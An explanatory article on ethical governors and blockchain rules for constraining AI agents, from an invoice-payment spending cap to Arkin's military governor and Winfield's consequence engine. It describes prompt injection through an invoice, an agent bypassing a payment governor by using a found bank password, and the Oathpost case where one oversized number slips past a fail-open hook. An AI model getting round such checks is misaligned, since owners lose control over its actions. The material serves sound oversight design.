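# Ethical governors and on-chain rules for constraining AI agents

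## What a governor is and what it means to put rules on a blockchain

An ethical governor is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks or changes the ones that break written rules. An agent is any system that perceives its surroundings, chooses, and acts towards a goal, such as a robot or a language model that can call tools like a web search or a payment service. The term "ethical governor" comes from military robotics, where Ronald Arkin's 2009 prototype checked a robot's use of weapons against the laws of war. On-chain rules are similar constraints stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In some designs the rules are text for the agent to read, and in others they are program code that rejects forbidden transactions.

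### One rule, three places

Suppose a small company has a language-model agent pay its suppliers' invoices, and the owner wants it to pay no more than 100 dollars a day. Agents already do this kind of work. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a live pilot in which AI agents pay approved invoices from start to finish through suppliers' web portals.

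The owner could put the limit in the model itself, by writing it into the model's starting instructions or by relying on a developer who has trained the model to respect spending limits. This takes the owner little effort, and it can cover rules that nobody knows how to program, such as "ask me if an invoice looks odd". But if the model makes a wrong decision, nothing stops the payment. The model may add up the day's spending incorrectly, or it may follow an instruction hidden in an invoice to send the money elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, concludes from such attacks that operators cannot simply trust the model's choice of tool and arguments, and need a check before the call runs.

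That check can sit between the agent and the payment tool. A separate program, the governor, receives every payment the agent proposes, adds it to the day's total and forwards it only if the sum stays within 100 dollars. A trick that fools the model doesn't change the governor's arithmetic. But the governor runs on the company's own computers, so whoever administers them can switch it off.

The last place is the account that holds the money. A bank can set a daily limit on a card, and on some blockchains the account can itself be a program with a cap in its code. The limit then applies to every request that reaches the account, including one from a thief who has stolen the agent's credentials. But the account usually has only the amount, the destination and its own history, not the invoice. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent using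 a company card can stay within the spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, a 100-dollar cap would not stop an agent from spending 80 dollars on concert tickets it had no authority to buy.

The word "constitution" appears in more than one of these places. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. In the post announcing it, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that the model's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". A constitution for agents on a blockchain can instead be a set of rules that a mechanism outside the model enforces, whatever the model has learned.

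### From proposal to permission

Governors for very different machines follow the same sequence. The agent observes its situation (an invoice for 45 dollars has arrived) and proposes an action (pay this supplier 45 dollars). Before any money moves, the governor checks the proposed action against its constraints, which are rules in a form that a program can evaluate. It then permits, blocks or changes the action. The 100-dollar limit is a prohibition, a constraint that forbids something. "Pay every approved invoice by its due date" would be an obligation, a constraint that requires something. A governor that only filters proposals handles obligations badly, because it has nothing to check if the agent proposes nothing.

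Say the agent has already paid out 70 dollars today. To catch the new payment the governor needs a description of the action (45 dollars, to whom), the relevant facts about the situation (70 dollars already spent), the rule, and the power to stop the payment. Without the second item, 45 dollars looks harmless. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a software framework for running language-model agents, writes the decision as a function:

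D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T stands for the available tools, A for the arguments of the call, Σ for the current state of the system and P for the policy in force. PROMPT means that the system asks a person. The formula leaves out the power to stop the action, which depends on whether the tool waits for the answer.

Applying a rule is often easier than establishing the facts it depends on. Two 60-dollar invoices might arrive together, and a poorly designed governor could check each against a total of zero before recording the other. Other facts take interpretation, such as whether an account number came from the approved invoice or from an email that arrived this morning. *ActGov* (2026) describes a check between the language model and its tools that uses a language model only to classify where a piece of data came from. Fixed rules then allow the action if and only if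 it falls within the permissions for the task and breaks no policy. Much simpler checks can be useful too. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short Python tests over the arguments of a call and the contents of a database, and found that they raised both the agent's success at its tasks and its safety.

Changing an action is less familiar than blocking it. Arkin's governor could suppress, restrict or transform a weapon system's output, in the summary given by Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, who propose a filter of their own between a machine's controller and its motors. Their filter looks for a small correction. If the controller proposes action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

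(u − u₀)² + η · Ψ(u)

where Ψ(u) measures how badly u breaks the rules (zero if it breaks none) and η sets how heavily a breach counts. Applied to a 130-dollar payment on a day with no earlier spending, with Ψ as the number of dollars above 100, the formula cuts the payment to 100 dollars only if η is at least 60. With η at 20 it settles on 120 dollars and the breach goes through, smaller than before. So a weighted penalty is no substitute for a prohibition unless the weight is large enough. It also makes more sense for a robot arm, which can slow down a little, than for a supplier who is owed 130 dollars.

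A payment either goes out or doesn't, but a robot's movement takes time and can go wrong partway through. The governance layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore determines whether an action may start, under what conditions, and which monitoring stays active while the robot carries it out.

### Mandatory mediation and failing closed

A governor can reliably constrain an agent only if no action can take effect without passing through its check, a condition called mandatory mediation. If the invoice agent can find the company's bank password in a file and open its own connection to the bank, it can make a payment that never reaches the governor on the payment tool. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) makes the general point that a control covers only what passes through it, and that agents can act through more routes than their official tools. A cap in the account comes closer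 to mandatory mediation, since the money has to leave from there. But the cap covers only that account, so an agent with access to two accounts can spend up to the daily limit of each.

In computer security, a mechanism that meets this condition has long been called a reference monitor. *General reference monitor concept*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a model of the properties that any mechanism enforcing a constraint must have. The properties usually listed are that the mechanism runs on every request, that nobody can tamper with it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. Repeat requests need checking too, and *Access Control and Authorization*, a course page from Portland State University, cautions against reusing a stored decision after the underlying authority has changed. A governor that approved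 a supplier in March and never checked again would keep paying that supplier after the owner had dropped them.

Sooner or later the check will fail, perhaps because the governor's server is down or the record of the day's spending is missing. A governor fails closed if it then blocks the action and fails open if it lets the action through. Failing closed delays some invoice payments, but failing open lets anyone who can break the check remove the limit.

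Shaw found a good example while testing Oathpost, a governance layer Shaw had built. The test policy capped one argument of a search tool at 100, and Oathpost could intercept the agent's calls at any of four points, which all relied on the same decision service. When a call arrived with the value 10³⁰, three of the points consulted the service and got a refusal. The fourth, a hook inside a coding agent, could not convert integers of 2⁵³ or more into the format it needed, so it never consulted the service. In sessions set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but recorded no decision. In sessions set to fail open, it let the call through, and only a counter of missing evidence went up. An agent in such a session could therefore get around a correct policy by writing one large number. Oathpost failed open by default, with an alert, even where the operator had switched enforcement on.

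According to the Portland State page, a list of banned items allows anything its author forgets to include, while a list of permitted items blocks it. So "pay only these twelve suppliers" is a safer rule than "do not pay these known fraudsters".

### Blockchains, keys and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger with copies held by many computers, called nodes. The nodes group entries into blocks, and each block includes a hash of the previous one (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018, *Blockchain Technology Overview*). A hash is a short digest of data that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes. Altering an old entry therefore breaks the link to the next block, and comparing the altered copy with the others reveals the change.

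A transaction is a message that asks the network to change the ledger, for instance by moving funds from one account to another. The sender signs it with a private key, or signing key. This is a secret number with a public partner, and anyone can use the public one to verify the signature. A valid signature proves that the sender had access to the key and says nothing about who the sender was or what they were thinking. *Ethereum accounts*, part of the documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, accordingly describes an ordinary account as one controlled by anyone with the private key. An agent that holds such a key can spend everything in the account, and the account in its basic form has no place for a daily cap. (One remedy is a session key, a limited key that works only within set conditions.)

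A cap needs a smart contract, a program that nodes store on the blockchain and run identically. Every node that runs it must reach the same result. A contract can hold money, and it has no private key of its own, so its code alone determines what leaves the account. *Introduction to smart contracts*, also from Ethereum's documentation, borrows a comparison from Nick Szabo, who defined the term in 1994: a contract is like a vending machine, which hands over the snack when it gets the right money and selection, with no shop assistant involved. The sample program on that page sells cupcakes. One line requires that the buyer has sent enough money, another that enough cupcakes are left, and if either test fails the sale does not happen. The invoice limit would take the same form:

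`require(spentToday + amount <= 100)`

The agent has already spent 70 dollars, so the transaction fails every time it asks this contract for another 45. Contracts also fail closed when a call needs more computation than its limit allows, because the nodes stop and discard the transaction.

Rules stored on a blockchain only as text get none of this protection. The nodes preserve the text and anyone with access can read it, but no node checks payments against it. Such a rule is an instruction to the model, like the owner's original note about 100 dollars, except that its master copy is better protected.

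### What the blockchain adds, and what it leaves out

A bank card with a daily limit does most of what this contract does. But the contract's rule is public, so a supplier can look up the cap before shipping anything, and any tampering with the payment record can be detected. No single party runs the program, so no administrator can quietly waive the limit unless the code gives someone that power. The cupcake contract lets only its owner refill the stock, and a spending contract could similarly let its owner raise the cap.

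Blockchains are not strictly immutable or beyond anyone's control, according to Yaga and colleagues, although people often say they are. A longer competing chain can replace the most recent blocks, so users wait for several more blocks before they treat a payment as final. On a permissioned blockchain, the owner or consortium that decides who may add blocks can replace as many as it wants. Users of an open network can also agree to undo a result. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in an Ethereum contract called the DAO and took about 50 million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. A clear majority of ether holders then voted for a new version of the blockchain that returned the funds. The nodes had run the contract as written, including the flaw, and only a collective decision outside the code reversed the result.

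The more serious limit for an invoice agent is that a contract can use only data that is already on the blockchain or included in a transaction. Ethereum's designers chose this deliberately, because if each node fetched a web page, the nodes might get different answers and could no longer agree on the outcome. An oracle, which is a person or service that supplies data to the contract, therefore has to provide any outside facts, and the contract cannot check whether they are right. The ledger doesn't show whether the paper was delivered, whether the invoice is genuine or whether the payment address really belongs to the supplier. A contract that holds ether also needs an outside exchange rate to apply the 100-dollar cap. The owner can avoid that by using tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a dollar each, but then the cap is counted in tokens and the owner has to trust the issuer.

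An off-chain governor, which runs outside the blockchain, is better placed to check the facts because it can open the invoice and query the delivery records. It may still get a wrong answer, since false inputs are a problem for digital systems in general, as Yaga and colleagues note. However, the company can switch off the governor far more easily than it can switch off a contract.

### Prevention, detection and punishment

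The checks described so far block a forbidden payment before it goes out. A company could also let the payment go through and look for breaches afterwards. Oathpost does this in its "observe" mode, which evaluates the policy and records the verdict but lets the action proceed regardless. Operators can therefore try out a new policy without disrupting work. Oathpost's log links each record to the previous one by a hash, as a blockchain does, although a single organisation can run it.

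Detection requires a complete record and somebody who reads it, but no power to stop anything. Its value depends on what that person can still do about a problem they find. A bank may be able to reverse a card payment, but Yaga and colleagues point out that once a thief with a stolen key has moved funds on a blockchain, the victim generally cannot undo the transaction. So detection alone is a weak safeguard for money held on a blockchain.

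Punishment imposes a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, a lost deposit or the loss of the right to act. It works only if the breach is detected, someone can judge the case, and the offender has something to take away. It also deters only those who consider the penalty before acting. The risk of a fine may make the agent's owner more careful, but it does little to stop a model from misreading an invoice.

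Human law relies heavily on punishment and compensation after the fact, and it tolerates vague rules because a judge can interpret them later. De Filippi and Hassan (2018), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, argue that code can enforce rules more efficiently than law can, but that the ambiguity and flexibility of legal rules are hard to translate into code. Even a rule as simple as the invoice limit has this problem. Suppose a pipe bursts and the plumber wants 130 dollars today. A human bookkeeper would probably pay, explain, and keep the job. The contract rejects the payment, and the repair is delayed until the owner finds another way to pay.

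## Checking actions against written prohibitions: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's 2009 prototype was the first practical design for an ethical governor. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built it with two students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM.

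The prototype enforces both the laws of war and rules of engagement. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, bind every armed force. Among other things, they require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Rules of engagement are a military's orders for one operation, and they set out when its forces may or must fire.

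Arkin took the name from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to hold their speed within safe limits. The software version is a bolt-on part that sits between the robot's controller, which chooses actions, and the motors and weapons that carry them out. Arkin's team meant it as a bottleneck for every lethal action, a case of mandatory mediation. If ρ is the response that the controller proposes and P is the set of permissible lethal responses, the governor computes

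G(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in P, and the null response otherwise

In the null response, the robot uses no force. Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the operator and the robot's planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission.

### From sensor data to assertions

The governor cannot apply a rule about hospitals directly to camera images, so a component called the evidence generator first turns the available information into short logical assertions. For each proposed response, it draws on the response itself, the output of the robot's perception, the geographical limits of the mission and any outside intelligence. One assertion might state that the target is inside a kill zone, an area where the mission allows attacks, and another that a medical facility is nearby. The generator posts the assertions on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor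 reads.

The most important assertion is that the robot has "discriminated" the target, meaning identified what it is. For each possible target, perception supplies a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as combatant or noncombatant and λ is a measure of certainty. Someone sets a threshold τ for each class before the mission. The robot may not attack a target whose λ is below the threshold, but it may manoeuvre to get a better look.

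### Constraints as records

Each rule is a record in a database. This is the one that protects cultural sites:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

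The two descriptions are included so that an operator can read why the governor blocked an action, and the governor does not use them in its decision. Another field classifies the constraint, for instance under proportionality or discrimination, and the governor uses this field to order the constraints.

The logical form is written in propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with words like AND and OR. (Richer logics can express duties and exceptions directly.) For a prohibition, the formula describes the forbidden situation, so it is true when the attack would break the rule. The formula differs slightly from the law it comes from. The law protects the building, while the formula forbids attacking an identified target within a certain distance of the building, which a programmer had to choose.

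Constraints from the laws of war go into long-term memory, which persists across missions, and changing them takes two-key permission. Constraints from the rules of engagement go into short-term memory for the current mission. Long-term memory holds only prohibitions, while short-term memory can also hold obligations. The laws of war can therefore stop the robot from firing, but an obligation to fire can come only from the mission's rules of engagement.

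### The decision procedure

The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it does not attack. Otherwise a component called the constraint marshaller fetches the active constraints, and the constraint interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp, evaluates each formula against the assertions on the blackboard. With F₁ to Fₙ as the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ as the obligations, an attack can go ahead only if

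¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ)

The robot may attack only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. The interpreter tests the prohibitions first. If any is true, the attack is forbidden, and if the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.

The second half of the formula, which is more unusual, forbids the robot to attack even an identified enemy far from anything protected unless a mission rule requires the attack. The obligations therefore work like the list of permitted suppliers, in that they can permit an attack but cannot make a passive robot act.

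An attack that passes still has to be proportionate. The collateral damage estimator starts with the most effective weapon on board and searches the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, predicts the casualties and building damage for each of the rest, and keeps the least destructive. It then uses a table to find how much collateral damage the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5, allows. Level 1 allows none, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. If the damage is too great, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again.

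The result goes to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the weapons. The permitter either allows the attack with the chosen weapon and position or suppresses it, in which case the robot resumes its mission. It also suppresses the attack if the estimator has no weapons left to consider.

### A cemetery and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation software. The robot was an uncrewed aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, searching for enemy forces along a set flight path. The necessity level was 2. The controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent one.

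In one scenario the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposes to attack them. The evidence generator posts these assertions, among others:

- the target is within a kill zone
- the robot has discriminated the target
- the target is near a cultural landmark
- the target is a muster (a gathering of soldiers)

The interpreter retrieves the active constraints, including the cultural proximity prohibition, whose formula requires a discriminated target and a nearby landmark. Both assertions are on the blackboard, so the formula is true and the constraint forbids the attack. Without checking whether a mission rule requires the attack, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter. The aircraft flies on, and the planning software receives the name of the constraint that caused the refusal. The governor holds fire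 because the cemetery counts as a landmark, and the same mourners in an open field would not trigger this rule.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition applies, and a mission rule requires the robot to engage enemy convoys. The estimator rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war protect it, or the apartment building, because the damage would be too great for a target of this importance. It finds a position from which a GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, would spare both buildings but might still kill the people in the taxi. The table allows low collateral damage at level 2, so the governor permits the attack.

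The estimator chose the GBU-12 because it tries the most effective weapon first and stops at the first acceptable result. In the team's data for a small convoy, the GBU-12 is 90% effective and endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet, while the Hellfire is 20% effective and endangers them within 20 feet. Because the search stopped before reaching the Hellfire, the estimator never tested whether that missile would have spared the taxi. It minimises the harm from a given weapon, but not necessarily the harm from the attack.

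These tests are thin evidence. The team developed a series of scenarios and described two, both on a simulated aircraft, with hypothetical weapon data and damage thresholds. They reported no error rates, so the tests don't show how often the governor would block a lawful attack or permit an unlawful one. Arkin (2009) wrote in the project's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, that the project had completed all its goals. The goal at this stage was to evaluate whether a governor was feasible. The scenarios do show the software applying its rules as designed when the assertions on the blackboard are true.

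### Knowing what the target is

The assertions might not be true in a real war. Arkin's team assumed that a robot could tell targets apart accurately and with known uncertainty. They called this a major assumption of their research and believed that technology would eventually make it possible. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* still lists better target discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining".

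The assumption covers the certainty figures as well as the labels. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the perception system labels 100 people as combatants, each with 0.95 certainty. If that figure is accurate, about five of them are civilians. If the system was trained on pictures from a different country and is right only 80% of the time, about twenty are civilians. The governor would treat all 100 the same way in both cases because it receives only the reported figure.

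The governor blocks an attack when perception reports low certainty, but its prohibitions seem to allow one when information is missing. A prohibition blocks an attack only when the assertions in its formula are true. If a hospital is missing from the map and no sensor recognises it, there is no assertion about it. The rule that protects hospitals then evaluates to false and the attack can proceed, unless the interpreter treats missing information as a reason to stop.

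In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, centres his case for banning such weapons on perception. He calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has built yet. On its own it cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier. Sharkey also says it has no inference engine. That is too harsh on the 2009 prototype, whose Lisp interpreter is a simple inference engine, but the interpreter only combines assertions and cannot question them.

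Sharkey thinks robots lack adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and the common sense to read a situation. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey's example of what machines could do is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly ones, and dives on the radar if there is no match. It cannot distinguish a radar that belongs to an air-defence battery from one on top of a school.

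Image recognition has improved much faster than Sharkey expected in 2012, so the point about sensors has lost some of its force. The point about definitions is still as strong, because whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep depends on facts that may not be visible in any image. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher otherwise critical of Arkin's case, agrees in *Robots and respect* that confining these weapons to narrow domains may partly solve the problem by making legitimate targets much easier to recognise.

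### Proportionality and guilt

Sharkey would not trust the governor to judge proportionality even if its perception were perfect. What Sharkey calls the easy problem is reducing collateral damage by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well, and US forces already had software for this, known as bugsplat. If a strike near a school would kill 200 children, such software might find a different bomb that would kill fifty. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, given the attack's military value and the number of civilians it would kill. Sharkey regards that as a qualitative judgement for an accountable commander.

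The collateral damage estimator solves at least a version of the easy problem, which is predicting how much damage an attack would cause. The hard problem is deciding how much damage a target justifies, and the governor looks that up in a table. People decided before the mission that level 2 targets justify low collateral damage, and they rated a whole area level 2 because it contained no known high-priority targets. When the governor permits the attack on the convoy, it applies those decisions, which people made without knowing about the taxi.

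Sharkey's other complaint is about vocabulary. The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for program labels, such as UNDERSTAND, that describe what a programmer hopes the code does. Sharkey's main exhibit is the "guilt" that Arkin added to the design. It is a single number, V_guilt, which goes up each time the system registers an ethical violation, and the machine relies on people to report those. The rule is

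IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P = ∅

Once guilt passes the maximum, the set of permissible lethal responses is empty and the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more accurate name. The mechanism could still be useful, since a robot that has made several mistakes probably should stop shooting. But a commander or legislator who hears that a robot feels guilt may trust it with decisions they would never give to a weapons disabler. Sharkey has the same worry about the term "ethical governor".

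### Who may decide to kill

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that the laws of war implicitly require human judgement, because the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity all call for it. He concludes that, whatever machines can perceive, people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case".

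A defender of the governor could reply that humans did exercise judgement when they wrote the constraints, set the thresholds and accepted responsibility for the mission. Asaro thinks this judgement comes too early, because a person has to consider the particular attack and the people it would affect, which nobody does by writing a general rule about convoys. The dispute is about whether deciding in advance about a type of situation can count as deciding about the individuals who turn out to be in it. Asaro's legal argument has a weakness. By Asaro's own account, the requirement for human judgement is only implicit in existing treaties, and Asaro wants a new treaty to make it explicit.

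Andreas Matthias, another philosopher, criticizes the comparison with Watt's governor in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). A mill owner wants a steam engine to run at a steady speed, and so has good reason to keep its governor working. But the military operator of a robot may want to carry out the very attack that the governor forbids. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design.

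The design lets operators get around the governor by switching off a constraint with an override. The prototype also has a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which explains to the operator why the robot refuses to fire. Two people can then authorize the attack anyway, and a message goes to military lawyers for later review. At that point the governor no longer prevents the attack, and any restraint comes from the fear of punishment. But "impossible" seems too strong, because armies also have selfish reasons to obey the law. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that these include war crimes charges, the morale of their troops and the hostility of local people.

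Matthias also objects to the governor metaphor itself. Watt's device measures and corrects an engine's deviation from a set speed, and Matthias denies that morality consists of correcting deviations from a reference action. The objection fits Arkin's guilt mechanism better than the governor proper, which acts before anything has gone wrong. More broadly, Matthias argues that this picture of morality leaves out conscience and dissent. Speaking to Reisener and Lehr (2012) in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias recalled Germans who saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich, and soldiers in the Arab Spring who would not shoot at their fellow citizens. Arkin's robot can also refuse an order, but only on grounds that its owners have written into its memory, and a government that wanted to fire on protesters would leave those grounds out.

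Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing law, rules of engagement and morality. The governor stores all its rules as "ethical constraints", although the military writes the rules of engagement itself, in secret and for its own purposes. In the interview, Matthias took an example from Arkin's book, the rules for the Kosovo conflict. One rule protects civilian objects from attack, while another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, which Matthias reads as covering civilian airliners. The governor would hold fire in this case because prohibitions always override obligations, provided that somebody had encoded the protection of civilian aircraft and the perception system recognised the airliner as civilian. Matthias's question about who checks the code is harder to answer, because the program would be secret and neither the public nor the enemy, who has an obvious interest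 in humane treatment, could inspect it.

### The comparison with soldiers

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy* that robots can come to behave better than human soldiers, and that this would save civilian lives even if the robots still made mistakes. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels neither fear nor anger. It may have better sensors, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It also need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot on a team with human soldiers could also report their crimes.

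Arkin's data on the human side of the comparison come from a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

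These figures are a good argument that something should change, but they don't show that robots would do better. There is no comparable figure for robots, and the two simulated scenarios give no rate of wrongful attacks. Sharkey would spend the money on ethical training and monitoring for soldiers instead. Matthias remarks that some shoppers steal, but nobody proposes leaving all shopping to machines.

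Even if robots compared favourably with soldiers, not everyone would accept their use. Sparrow objects that Arkin's argument depends on a contested, essentially consequentialist view of ethics, in which fewer wrongful deaths make a practice right. Someone who agrees with Asaro could accept that robots would kill fewer civilians and still hold that no machine may make the choice. In the project's own survey, 66% of respondents wanted stricter ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life in open warfare or covert operations. According to Arkin's final report, the typical respondent was a young American or Western European man with a positive attitude to robots, so hostility to robots probably doesn't explain these answers.

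### What became of the project

Arkin got "little or no feedback" from the Department of Defense after handing in the work and did not know whether it would ever use the governor. He later told Robohub that the laboratory had developed an "intervening" version for health care. In November 2026 the 128 states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

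## Predicting consequences before acting: the consequence engine

Arkin's governor compares a proposed attack with written descriptions of forbidden situations. In 2014 Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and two colleagues built a governor that predicts the consequences of each action. Its core, which they called a consequence engine, simulates the robot and its surroundings. The engine tries every available action in the simulation, scores the result for the robot and for anyone nearby, and filters the actions by those scores.

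The engine evaluates all the robot's possible next actions, so it can select a rescue as well as veto a harmful action. Dennis and Fisher (2018) call this proactivity in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* and note that most machine-ethics systems of the time lacked it.

### Four actions and a hole

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) explain the method with the example of a person walking towards a hole. A nearby robot can take four actions. The engine simulates each one and scores the danger to the robot and to the person separately, where 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into the hole.

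| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

A short rule then filters the actions:

IF the human is equally safe whatever the robot does

THEN keep the actions that are safe for the robot

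ELSE keep the action or actions that are least dangerous for the human

The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the ELSE branch applies, and the robot should take the action with the lowest score, "ahead right". This means bumping into the person, although the robot would be perfectly safe standing still. A fixed prohibition on colliding with people would have blocked the only action that helps.

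Taken literally, the rule doesn't always protect the robot. Suppose the person is standing safely to the robot's right, and only the robot is heading for the hole. The human's scores are now 0, 0, 4 and 0. They still differ, so the rule keeps all three actions that score 0, including the one that drives the robot into the hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilds the engine on a small grid so that its properties can be proved. This version fixes the problem with a second filter, which takes the actions that are best for humans and keeps only those that are best for the robot.

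### One human in danger, then two

Winfield's team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and a second e-puck, H, stood in for a human. H drove straight towards a virtual hole, 60 cm square, that it could not detect. But its infrared sensors made it turn away from obstacles, so A could rescue it by getting in its way.

A's engine ran every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle allowed 300 seconds of simulated time. Each simulation covered 10 seconds, so the engine could test about 30 actions, which were moves to points on a grid around the hole and A's destination. To rank so many, the team replaced the if-then rule with a weighted sum, in which one term favoured moves towards A's destination and a stronger one favoured moves towards any robot in danger.

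When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, diverted H in every run, and then continued to its destination.

The team then added a second "human", H2, at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in 19 (about 58%), including both in 3 (9%), and saved neither in the other 14. In a blog post about the work, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) describes one failure as "really great dithering".

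A failed in those runs because nothing in the engine favored either robot. The engine detected danger to both, A tried to rescue both at once, and by the time it turned away it could no longer reach either. The successes came by chance, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, and the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. The engine ran only twice a second, so A was already heading for that robot before the engine could detect danger to the other. After the first rescue, only one robot was still in danger, and A occasionally had time to rescue it too.

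So the 58% mostly reflects how uneven the starts were, and a more precise laboratory might have produced a lower figure. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is reasonable, but a robot that tossed a coin and stuck to the result would treat both humans equally and would probably save more of them.

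### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. Their Ethical Layer sits on top of an ordinary robot controller. About once a second, the system generates a few options, then predicts and evaluates the outcome of each.

In these tests the options were two marked locations, one of them dangerous, and three points where the robot could intercept the human, again played by another robot. The layer inferred where the human was going from the direction of its gaze. It assumed that both robots would walk in straight lines and stop if they came within half a metre of each other. It then scored the safety of each from its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous location:

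safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the danger itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If an option would leave the human's safety at 0.75 or less, the layer judges it by that number alone. Otherwise it considers the robot's own safety and whether the robot is obeying orders.

The weights follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order. In one test, the human ordered the robot to go to a dangerous place, and the robot went. In another, the human gave an order and then walked towards danger. The robot blocked the human's path before carrying out the order.

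To make interception easier, the experimenters had the "human" walk at about 3 cm a second and let the robot move at up to 8 cm a second. A real pedestrian walks at more than a metre a second.

### One changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used the same system to show how easily someone could abuse it. They imagined a person playing a shell game against a swindler with the help of a robot that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory version, one Nao robot played the human and another played the assistant. They stood in front of two buttons, and only the assistant knew which was correct. The assistant could go to either button, point to either button, or do nothing, and its Ethical Layer assumed that the human would follow its advice.

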